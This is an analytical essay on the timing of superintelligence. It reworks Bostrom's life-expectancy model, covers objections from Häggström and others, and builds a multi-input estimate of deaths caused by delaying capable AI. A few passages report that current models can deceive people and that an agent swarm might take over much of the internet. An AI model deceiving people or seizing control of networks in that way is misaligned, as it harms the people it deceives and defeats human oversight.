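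The 97% figure drew a lot of criticism. He replied to a commenter that he had meant to show only that life expectancy goes up at any risk below 97%, given his assumptions, not that such a risk was "acceptable". He also agreed that the 1,400 years was somewhat arbitrary and chosen to illustrate the point. The assumptions leave out the option of launching later, so the threshold is little help in deciding whether to wait.

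It also treats death as the worst possible outcome. Several commenters thought a near miss could be worse, for example if a few people controlled obedient superintelligence and had permanent power over everyone else. That would lower the threshold. But Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of building one could be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction.

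### How long to wait

Bostrom's timing model, which has already appeared in the case of falling death rates, rests on a formula for life expectancy. Someone alive today who has to wait t years for the launch can expect to live

(1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) ÷ m₁

more years. The first part is the time lived during the wait. The second part multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance that the launch goes well, and then by the years of life that follow. The total is highest at

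t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

where

- t* is the best number of years to wait
- p₀ is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens today
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance; if it falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g)
- m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400)
- ln is the natural logarithm.

If the number in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

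In the earlier example of a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the bracket is 0.2 × (0.025 + 0.105) ÷ (0.025 − 0.0007), or about 1.07. Dividing its logarithm by r gives a wait of 0.67 years, the same eight months found before. The risk at launch is then 18.6%.

Those eight months hardly matter to the people in the model. Launching at once gives them an expected 1,120 years of life, and waiting for the best moment gives them 1,120.8. Waiting five years gives them 1,094, about 2% less, and cuts the risk of extinction to 11.8%. Anyone who values humanity's survival even a little, apart from their own lifespan, would probably wait the five years.

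### Testing the death rate

By the plain count, it was best to wait until the risk fell to about 7%, while by Bostrom's formula, it is best to launch at 18.6%. Nearly all of the difference comes from m₀, the yearly risk of death. The formula uses 2.5%, which is roughly the risk for a 71-year-old American man and implies about 200 million deaths a year worldwide.

Bostrom chose his constant death rate to match 40 years of remaining life, his rounded difference between world life expectancy (about 73) and the median age (a little over 30). The real annual death rate of 0.77% would imply 130 remaining years, which is too many. A constant death rate can match either today's deaths or people's remaining years, but not both.

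Under UN projections, about 21% of the people alive in 2026 will have died by 2050. A constant annual death rate of 2.5% would overstate that share at 45%, and a constant 0.77% would understate it at 17%.

A life table avoids the problem by letting the hazard rise. It can be approximated by taking the deaths the UN projects for each year, subtracting the deaths of children born since 2026, and dividing by the number of people alive in 2026 who are still living. The resulting hazard is about 0.9% a year by the mid-2030s. The table shows the best length of wait under each of the three hazards, starting from a 20% risk of catastrophe.

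| Yearly fall in the risk of catastrophe | Constant 2.5% (Bostrom) | Constant 0.77% | Rising as people age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none |
| 5% | none | 10 years | 8 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 11 years | 9½ years |
| 20% | 3 years | 8½ years | 8 years |
| 50% | 2½ years | 4 years | 4 years |

The life-table answer lies between the other two, but much closer to the one based on the real death rate. Everyone who reaches a successful launch gets 1,400 years, however long they would have lived without it, so the best date depends on how many people die while waiting. For waits of a few years, the current death rate is therefore a better input than 2.5%. The 2.5% rate correctly implies 40 remaining years of life, but that figure barely affects the timing. It matters for the 97% threshold, where the alternative is never to launch.

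This correction is new arithmetic that does not appear in Bostrom's paper or, it seems, in any of the replies to it. It does not overturn all of his results. If life after the launch is twice as good, people discount later years by 3%, and the same 20% risk falls by 10% a year, the best choice is to launch at once with his death rate and to wait a little over two years with the real one. The difference is smaller in this version because waiting also deprives the living of a better life, and that loss doesn't depend on the death rate.

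A commenter also worried that the timing model could postpone launch forever, because a three-year wait calculated now might be followed by another three-year wait when someone reruns the model next year. That doesn't happen as long as the risk keeps falling. The risk level at which launching becomes worthwhile stays the same, so each year of progress brings the launch a year closer.

### The best date depends on age

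Bostrom says that people who are old, ill or miserable should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable. The next table uses the formula to quantify this, applying the Gompertz rule for American men and again assuming a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year.

| Age now | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 40 | 14 years |
| 50 | 9½ years |
| 60 | 5 years |
| 70 | 1 year |
| 75 | none |

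A 75-year-old gains nothing by waiting, because his risk of dying during the delay is greater than the risk that the safety work would remove. A world average therefore hides a conflict of interest between old and young. People also care about each other. A grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while her grandchildren might want an earlier one for hers, and Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

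In one part of his analysis, he gives extra weight to the worst off. This mostly favors an earlier date, because the poor and the sick have less to lose and, on average, less time to wait. But he also describes how a delay could drag on if the people who decide are always fairly young and healthy, since each new group could have its own good reasons to wait a few more decades.

### Consent and other objections

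The mathematician Olle Häggström accepts that an aligned superintelligence could extend lives enormously. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the calculation counts only people alive today, and counts their years and well-being but few of their other wishes. It leaves out his own concern for future generations. He suspects that most people, if asked what risk of extinction they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would rudely reject the question.

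Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. The surgery comparison is weakest here, because a patient chooses an operation for himself, while a company that launches superintelligence chooses for eight billion other people. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, though he doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly say they know of nobody who has asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in danger for a chance at a cure.

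An earlier paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025), opens with a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two close relatives. Everyone would refuse, including anyone using Bostrom's method, since a 1% chance of losing 40 years of life is an expected loss of nearly five months. The example works better as an argument about asking the passengers than about how much risk a large benefit can justify.

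In a footnote, Bostrom allows the chance of extinction to stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. A commenter objected that this treats a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as certainly killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the second deal monstrous, and the first is arguably worse because it probably leaves nobody to carry on. The problem remains with more moderate numbers. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the timing formula is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%.

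He replied that killing people chosen by lottery might differ morally from letting technology proceed, even if the numbers match, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. These are reasons to reject the claim that the two deals are equivalent, but not reasons to tolerate a 32% chance of extinction.

Bostrom generally defends the work as a study of one moral view among several, and doesn't claim that view is the right one. In the preface to the online version, he adds that judging the best timeline overall would require considering factors he left out. Häggström finds this too convenient, because policymakers may take the conclusion and ignore the conditions. His concern about how people will use the paper is reasonable, though working out what a single moral view implies is ordinary philosophy.

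### What the extra time would buy

The benefit of a delay depends on what safety researchers can do with it. Amodei thinks the pause campaigners wanted in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time could hardly act on their own, let alone deceive anyone. He compares doing safety research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can act on their own and deceive people, so researchers can learn a great deal from them about how to build AI well and how it goes wrong.

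He changed his mind about the pace because AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet.

Amodei expects the extra year or two he wants to reduce the risk greatly, but he doesn't say by how much. Counting only deaths, a two-year delay must cut the chance of extinction by about 1.5 percentage points to save as many lives as it loses. If "greatly" means by half, the delay is worthwhile for anyone who puts the initial risk above about 3%. That threshold is lower if other obstacles would have held up cures anyway, because slower AI progress would then delay treatment by less than two years. His proposal is therefore compatible with his own forecast that AI will cure most major diseases. The two would conflict only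 if he thought the danger was very small or that research could do little about it.

Bostrom also expects time for safety work to be worth more at a late stage. In his more detailed model, safety improves at a moderate pace until researchers have a system capable of AGI. It then improves very fast for some weeks or months while they study that system, fairly fast for about another year, and more slowly after that. He therefore often favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months to a few years. In some cases, it is even worth speeding up the early stage to reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner.

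A plan like that needs people who will stop. Each company would have a finished product and rivals close behind, and Bostrom says any lead is currently a matter of months. He finds a pause by the leading company fairly attractive because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up, but for the same reason it may be too short to do much.

In another version, researchers don't know how dangerous the system is and run repeated safety tests. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk of causing catastrophe, so a system with a 90% risk usually fails and one with a 10% risk usually passes. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. This policy can do better than any launch date fixed in advance, but only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

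A delay can also increase the risk. Bostrom lists several ways this might happen, including research moving to less careful countries, an exemption that pushes AI into the military, and computing power accumulating during the pause, so that progress jumps when it resumes. A pause that comes too early may also discredit the next one. The break-even calculation should therefore use the expected reduction in risk from a pause that is actually achievable. A badly designed pause could raise the risk instead, and then no reduction in risk would offset the deaths from the delay.

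### The case for speed

One writer in effective altruist debates argued in 2025 that people who want to delay AI unknowingly rely on a preference for the human species. The usual argument compares AI to an asteroid. An asteroid would end everything, so preventing the impact matters more than almost any benefit to people alive now. But an AI that killed or displaced humanity might build its own civilisation, and the writer sees no reason to assume that civilisation would be worth less than ours.

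On this view, human extinction would still be a disaster for the people it killed. But those people could also benefit from faster medicine, so it is fair to compare their risk of dying from AI with their risk of dying without it. The writer thinks acceleration is the sensible personal choice if the risk of extinction is below about 15%, and delay is sensible if it is above about 50%.

Commenters answered that nobody knows whether AI would be conscious or have anything worth wanting, and that people are entitled to prefer a future with humans in it. The writer replied that nobody knows AI would lack these things, either. That is fair, but it gives no reason to expect the future to turn out well after AI has killed everyone.

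The 15% figure also doesn't determine whether to wait. A man facing a 10% risk might still be better off waiting a year if that would lower the risk to 8%. Defenders of speed usually also have to claim that delay would reduce the danger very little. One of them said so in another exchange from 2025, where an opponent thought that a well-timed five-year pause could halve the risk. Most of their disagreement came from these different guesses about how much delay would help.

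The same exchange produced several figures for how much extinction risk would be worth accepting to get AI a year sooner. The last column multiplies each one by 8.3 billion people.

| View | Acceptable extinction risk per year gained | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Plain count of deaths | 0.77% | 64 million |
| Defender of speed, on common-sense values | closer to 1% than 0.1% | towards 83 million |
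| Supporter of a pause, on common-sense values | 0.1% | 8.3 million |
| Guess at what society would endorse | 0.01% | 830,000 |
| Supporter of a pause, on personal values | 0.002% | 170,000 |

The supporter of a pause was willing to accept a risk of up to 0.1% overall, but mainly because a war or some other shock during the delay might leave AI in worse hands. The 0.002% figure applies if the only harm from delay is that people die in the meantime.

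Both used people's behaviour as evidence of what common sense supports. The defender of speed said that societies spend far more on health care than on preventing extinction. The other replied that they spend very little on defeating ageing, and that most people care much more about children growing up than about the old living to 130. Both may be right about the spending, but neither budget shows what people would choose if they faced this trade-off directly.

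### Counting future generations

In all the models so far, a year of waiting is bad because living people die during it. If the aim is instead to protect humanity's whole future, those deaths hardly affect how long to wait, because other people will be born and humanity will continue. The main danger of waiting is then that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity first.

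*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, a 2021 post by Binder, considers a case in which the risk from AI falls by 10% a year and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. In that case, it is best to launch when the risk from AI has fallen to about 1%, which takes about 29 years if it starts at 20%.

| What a year of waiting risks | Launch when the risk from AI is | Wait, starting from 20% |
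|---|---|---|
| Deaths of living people, at Bostrom's 2.5% a year | 18.6% | 8 months |
| Deaths of living people, at realistic rates | about 7% | 9½ years |
| Extinction from other causes, at 0.1% a year | about 1% | 29 years |

The 0.1% figure is only an illustration, and the length of the best wait depends on it. If the danger from other causes were 1% a year, the best wait would be about eight years, slightly shorter than the realistic wait for people who care only about the living. So counting future generations favours a long delay only if the world is fairly safe without superintelligence.

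Many people probably hold a view somewhere in between. One commenter on Bostrom's paper supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example with a 20% risk, that sacrifice would extend the wait from eight months to almost eleven years, even with Bostrom's high death rate, and lower the risk at launch from 18.6% to 6.4%.

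## A full estimate worked through, and how to check someone else's

For a one-year delay in capable AI, a full estimate multiplies five inputs:

toll = baseline deaths per year × preventable share × pass-through × share that other progress would not have prevented × chance that AI goes well

"Goes well" means that AI produces the treatments rather than causing a catastrophe. The estimate should use the probability that AI goes well without the delay, because only AI that arrived on time could have saved a patient who dies during the delay. Each input also has to assume the ones before it, so the pass-through should be the one for the treatments counted in the preventable share.

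Here are three sets of inputs. They are illustrative, and the high case is just the simple sum.

| | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline deaths per year | 62 million | 62 million | 62 million |
| Preventable share | 100% | 60% | 20% |
| Pass-through | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Not prevented by other progress | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Chance that AI goes well | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| Toll of a one-year delay | 62 million | 17.6 million | 1.5 million |

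In the middle case, 60% of the 62 million deaths are preventable, or 37.2 million. A pass-through of 0.7 lowers that to 26.0 million, other progress lowers it to 19.5 million, and the 10% chance of a catastrophe lowers it to 17.6 million. None of the four deductions looks extreme, but together they reduce the original 62 million by almost three quarters.

### Better inputs

The weakest inputs in that table are the baseline and the allowance for other progress, and they have to be fixed together. The middle case subtracts a quarter from the number of deaths in 2023 for medical progress, which leaves 46.5 million, but it doesn't account for population ageing. The UN projects 80 million deaths in 2040, allowing for both medical progress and ageing.

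A better baseline is the UN's projection of deaths for around the year when patients would miss the treatments. Under today's rules, a drug that capable AI discovered in 2028 would reach patients in about 2035, and the rollout would take years more, so 2040 is a reasonable choice. The allowance for other progress then only has to cover what the UN projection leaves out. If existing AI and other research made death rates fall by an extra half to one percentage point a year, there would be 7 to 13% fewer deaths in 2040 than projected, so 90% of the UN figure is a fair middle value. The low case can use 75%, which requires an extra two points a year.

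Other forecasts of ordinary progress would hardly change this. IHME's *Global life expectancy to increase by nearly 5 years by 2050* (2024) forecasts a rise from 73.6 years in 2022 to 78.1 in 2050, slightly faster than the UN's forecast. The difference between the two comes to about 3% of deaths by 2040 under the Gompertz rule. Some evidence suggests that existing AI could add more progress. *Must AI cure cancer?* describes a Goldman Sachs analysis of roughly 100 drug candidates developed with AI that found an overall success rate of about 10%, compared with 6% historically. But the largest gains came in the early phases, and late trials could still reverse them.

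The preventable share can be compared with a forecast from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI experts and forecasters who answer regular surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the panel's summer 2026 forecasts of American life expectancy. The median expert expects it to rise from 79 years now to 85 by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and to 95 if it is rapid. By the Gompertz rule, those ten extra years require death rates about 60% lower. That matches the middle value for the preventable share, but the experts expect it in 2100, so 60% in the 2040s is optimistic by their standard. However, their slow scenario already includes AI that is a capable assistant to human workers, so the gap between rapid AI and today's AI should be wider.

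The same survey shows why the baseline has to come first. About 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2023. The median expert forecasts 1.65 million deaths from them in 2050 with slow AI and 500,000 with rapid AI. In that forecast, rapid AI prevents 1.15 million deaths, which is 57% of the total fall since 2023 but 70% of the deaths that would remain with slow AI. Multiplying the 1.65 million by 57% would subtract the progress made with slow AI twice, because the 1.65 million already accounts for it.

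A share of 60% doesn't necessarily require a cure for ageing, either. *The Economic Value of Avoidable Mortality* compares actual death rates with the lowest that researchers have observed or projected, and finds that 69% of the deaths in 2019, or 40 million, were avoidable by that standard. Many of those people needed a better hospital or a higher income more than a new drug. Several LEAP forecasters made the same point about infections, although some thought AI might help by reducing poverty.

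The pass-through stays at 0.7 because nobody has measured anything better.

The chance that AI goes well is the input informed people disagree about most. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median LEAP expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid. A catastrophe here means that more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. That 10% supports the 90% chance of success in the middle case. But the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50%. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a 75% chance of catastrophe in a worked example of full-speed development. The economist Li Gan, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), takes that as the upper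 end of a range and also tries 25%. An 80% chance of success is too high for a low case, so the table below uses 50%.

| | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline deaths per year | 80 million | 80 million | 80 million |
| Preventable share | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| Pass-through | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Not prevented by other progress | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| Chance that AI goes well | 100% | 90% | 50% |
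| Toll of a one-year delay | 72 million | 27.2 million | 1.8 million |

The middle estimate is now more than 50% larger. The high case uses a preventable share of 90% rather than 100% because people with young bodies can still die in wars and car crashes. It still assumes that AI is certain to go well. Few people believe that, and most of those who want faster progress don't.

### Which input moves the result most

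The next table starts from 27.2 million and changes one input at a time. The ranges for the last four inputs come from the low and high cases. The baseline ranges from the number of deaths in 2023 to the number the UN expects in 2050.

| Input changed | Range | Toll |
|---|---|---|
| Preventable share | 20% to 90% | 9 to 41 million |
| Pass-through | 0.3 to 1.0 | 12 to 39 million |
| Chance that AI goes well | 50% to 100% | 15 to 30 million |
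| Baseline deaths | 62 to 92 million | 21 to 31 million |
| Not prevented by other progress | 75% to 100% | 23 to 30 million |

The preventable share matters most, followed by the pass-through. This ranking depends only on how wide the inputs' ranges are in proportion, because the inputs are multiplied together and a 10% change in any of them changes the result by 10%. The most useful input to refine is therefore the one with the widest proportional range. With the AI Futures Project's 25% chance of success, the toll falls to 7.6 million, and the chance that AI goes well becomes about as important as the preventable share.

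Better death statistics would improve the estimate very little. Switching between the UN's figure and the Global Burden of Disease study's would change the middle estimate by about 700,000, while knowing whether medicine will cure cancer or reverse ageing would change it by tens of millions.

### A year's pause and a year's delay

All these figures are for capable AI that arrives a year late. A one-year pause may delay it by much less, because companies can keep installing chips while they wait. Gan models the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed it takes 18 months. Computing power doubles every six months, but quadrupling it only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year. If companies cut the share of their computing power that goes to research from x₀ to x, the period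 lasts T months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(x₀/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

If they halve the share of computing power spent on research, the right-hand side is about 3.59 and T is 22.1 months, so the result arrives only about four months later.

Under the same assumptions, if all research pauses for one year at the start, research capacity doubles by the end of the pause, and work that would have taken 18 months then takes about 11 months.

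| When a one-year pause in research begins | Capable AI arrives later by |
|---|---|
| At the start of the 18 months | 5 months |
| After 9 months | 8 months |
| After 15 months | 11 months |

With the middle inputs, a pause at the start would cause about 12 million deaths instead of 27 million. Gan's numbers describe a scenario, not any company's actual progress, but the direction of the change is hard to dispute as long as chip production continues.

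### Inputs that move together

Multiplying middle values works if the inputs are independent, but these are related. If AI can reverse ageing within a few years of arriving, the lack of AI was almost certainly what held up the cures, so delaying AI would delay them by nearly as long. If AI is only a modest help, hospitals and regulators are more likely to be the obstacle.

Suppose two worlds are equally likely, each with 80 million baseline deaths. In one, AI prevents 90% of deaths and the pass-through is 1.0. In the other, it prevents 10% and the pass-through is 0.1. This example leaves out the other inputs. A one-year delay causes 72 million deaths in the first world and 800,000 in the second, or 36.4 million on average. Someone who averages the inputs first gets a preventable share of 50% and a pass-through of 0.55, which give a toll of 22 million. That is 40% too low, even though both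 averages are correct.

Some links work the other way. The LEAP experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. So the scenarios with the best medicine are also the most dangerous, and multiplying averages misses that too. Rapid AI would also bring treatments sooner, when fewer people die each year than will later.

It's safer to describe a few whole scenarios, calculate the toll in each, and average only at the end. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked experts about three levels of AI progress by 2030, and the next table uses weights from that survey. The rapid scenario includes AI that develops new cancer cures by itself. The baselines are the UN's projections for 2035, 2040 and 2045. The chances that AI goes well under rapid and slow progress also come from the LEAP experts, and the chance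 under moderate progress is set between those two. The other inputs are guesses.

| | Rapid | Moderate | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 23% | 49% | 28% |
| Baseline deaths per year | 74 million | 80 million | 86 million |
| Preventable share | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Pass-through | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Not prevented by other progress | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| Chance that AI goes well | 90% | 95% | 98% |
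| Toll of a one-year delay | 45.6 million | 20.5 million | 2.0 million |

The average is 0.23 × 45.6 + 0.49 × 20.5 + 0.28 × 2.0, or 21.1 million. Averaging each input before multiplying would give 18.0 million, about 15% too low. The error is smaller than in the two-world example because the scenarios are less extreme and the danger of rapid AI offsets part of its medical benefit.

Half of the 21.1 million comes from the rapid scenario, which has less than a quarter of the weight. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the rapid scenario to the slow one would lower the average by 4.4 million. The weights therefore deserve more scrutiny than they usually get, and the ones used here have two problems.

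The shares are forecasts of how the panellists will answer in 2030, not really probabilities of the scenarios. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) words it, the average expert thinks 23% of the panellists will say in 2030 that the world most resembles the rapid scenario. An expert who is certain that the panel will split 23 to 77 gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everybody will choose "rapid", though their beliefs about AI are quite different. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticises the survey report for presenting the shares as probabilities.

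It also objects that even the slowest scenario is extremely aggressive, which leaves no option for someone who expects AI to do less. A reader who agrees can add a fourth scenario with a toll near zero. If it gets a 20% weight and the other three weights shrink in proportion, the average falls to about 17 million. Amodei himself gives some reason for caution about the rapid scenario. He told an interviewer in July 2026 that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress a year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*.

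The chance that AI goes well can also depend on the delay itself. In Gan's model, three competing companies finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 4.1%. The estimate of deaths from the delay still uses the 25% chance of success from the faster scenario, because that is the AI patients would have had without the limit. Multiplying by 96% would overstate the deaths, because it assumes that AI finished in 18 months would be as safe as AI finished in 69.

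### Checking a quoted figure

Most quoted figures come without a list of inputs, but a few questions will usually recover them.

1. **Which deaths does it count?** Sixty million means every death, including murders. Two thirds of that means ageing. The figure should also match the years in which patients would miss the treatments.
2. **Over what period?** A count that stops before the rollout is finished misses part of the toll. For a treatment that halts ageing, a count of only one year misses nearly all of it.
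3. **Compared with what?** If the comparison is with medicine frozen at today's level, the figure needs a deduction for other progress, but a much smaller one if it starts from the UN's projection.
4. **What is late, by how much, and at which stage?** It could be a training run, capable AI, its release or the treatments themselves. A year's delay to the treatments needs no pass-through. A year's pause in research needs two conversions, from the pause to the arrival of AI and from there to the patients.
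5. **Does it include the chance of failure?** If not, multiply by the chance that AI goes well. If the figure also subtracts lives saved by greater safety, it is a net result, and nobody should compare it with a toll.

One estimate worth checking is that reaching longevity escape velocity a year sooner would save 36.5 million lives of 1,000 QALYs each. It also appears in *A general framework for evaluating aging research*, which calls it conservative.

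The post's estimate uses an out-of-date figure of 100,000 deaths a day from ageing, or about 36.5 million a year. Two thirds of the deaths the UN expects in 2040 would be about 53 million. The estimate assumes that everybody who would have died of ageing that year is saved, so it has to measure the delay up to the point when the treatments have reached everyone. It also ignores people too frail for the first treatments to help. It makes a fair comparison with a world that reaches escape velocity a year later, but anyone who quotes the figure against slower AI also has to estimate how much a year of slower AI would delay escape velocity. The estimate leaves out the chance of failure because the post treats raising the probability of ever reaching escape velocity as a separate benefit.

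With the middle values for the missing inputs, the toll of a one-year delay in AI is about 30 million deaths (53 million × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9). That is fairly close to 36.5 million, but only because the effects of using an old death count and omitting the deductions roughly cancel. The figure of 1,000 QALYs needs a separate check because it depends heavily on the discount rate.
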